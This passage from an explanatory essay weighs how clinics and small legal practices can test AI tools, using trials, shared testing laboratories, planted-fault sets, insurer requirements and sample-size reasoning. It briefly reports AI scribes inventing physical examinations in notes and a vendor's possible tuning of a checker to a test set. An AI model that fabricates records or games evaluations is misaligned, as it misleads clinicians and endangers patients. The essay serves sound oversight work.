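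Most of this is beyond a small practice. A clinic with 200 AI outputs a month would take 15 months to reach 2,995, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model. CHCANYS, an association of community health centers in New York State, says its members struggle with small compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. Large institutions struggle too, and IHI notes that most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

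Refusing the tools can also leave people worse off. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, and 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories. Normand and colleagues note that the trial detected no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, though patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. If clinicians made treatment errors in 10% of visits, the 13% reduction in those errors would prevent 13 per 1,000 visits. A tool that introduced one new error per 1,000 visits would still be worth having unless that error was more than 13 times as harmful as the average error it prevented. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer faces a similar choice, because the alternative to imperfect AI advice may be no advice.

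This is a good argument for using AI as a second look. The Nairobi tool commented on decisions that clinicians were making anyway, so when it missed something, the patient was usually no worse off than without it. The argument is much weaker when a checker decides which outputs go unread. A sole practitioner who reads every judgment she cites can safely use AI to find cases without measuring the tool's recall, but she needs to test a checker before letting it choose which judgments she reads.

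Shared laboratories could do much of the testing that small practices can't. Fox and colleagues report on a companion study that tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, and two of the scribes invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. Every clinic choosing a scribe can use the results of one such study. The Leapfrog test of hospital drug alerts already runs nationally, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers outside assessors a common method and report template.

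But a laboratory can't set the threshold for a particular clinic, since none of the thresholds Fox and colleagues chose on constructed notes worked on real ones. Its independence also matters, because a laboratory that depended on vendors' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

Vendors could instead supply sets of planted faults for customers to run on their own systems. This would spare a clinic the work of making convincing faults. But a vendor could choose easy faults or tune its checker to the set. An independent body could keep some of the faults secret. Fox and colleagues similarly set aside 151 pairs of notes in advance and kept them from the program that rewrote their prompts, so it could not tailor a prompt to those notes.

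Insurers could make testing a condition of malpractice cover, or charge less to those who test. They reach even sole practitioners, and they lose money when a checker fails. But their incentive is weaker for omissions, because they learn from claims, and clients rarely claim over an argument or precedent that nobody noticed was missing. Insurers might also ask only for a written policy. To make work safer, they would have to ask for test results, because formal oversight isn't enough. The lawyer who filed invented citations in the Delaware fee case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

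Even a small clinic can do some of its own testing. It could list the few drugs for which an AI error would be most dangerous and have a pharmacist review 59 unflagged recommendations for them after each change of model. At five minutes each, the review would take about five hours. If the pharmacist is good at spotting severe errors and finds none, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of those recommendations contain one. A rate near 5% would still be too high for the clinic to stop reading the recommendations, but the pharmacist would almost certainly find an error that affected one in ten.
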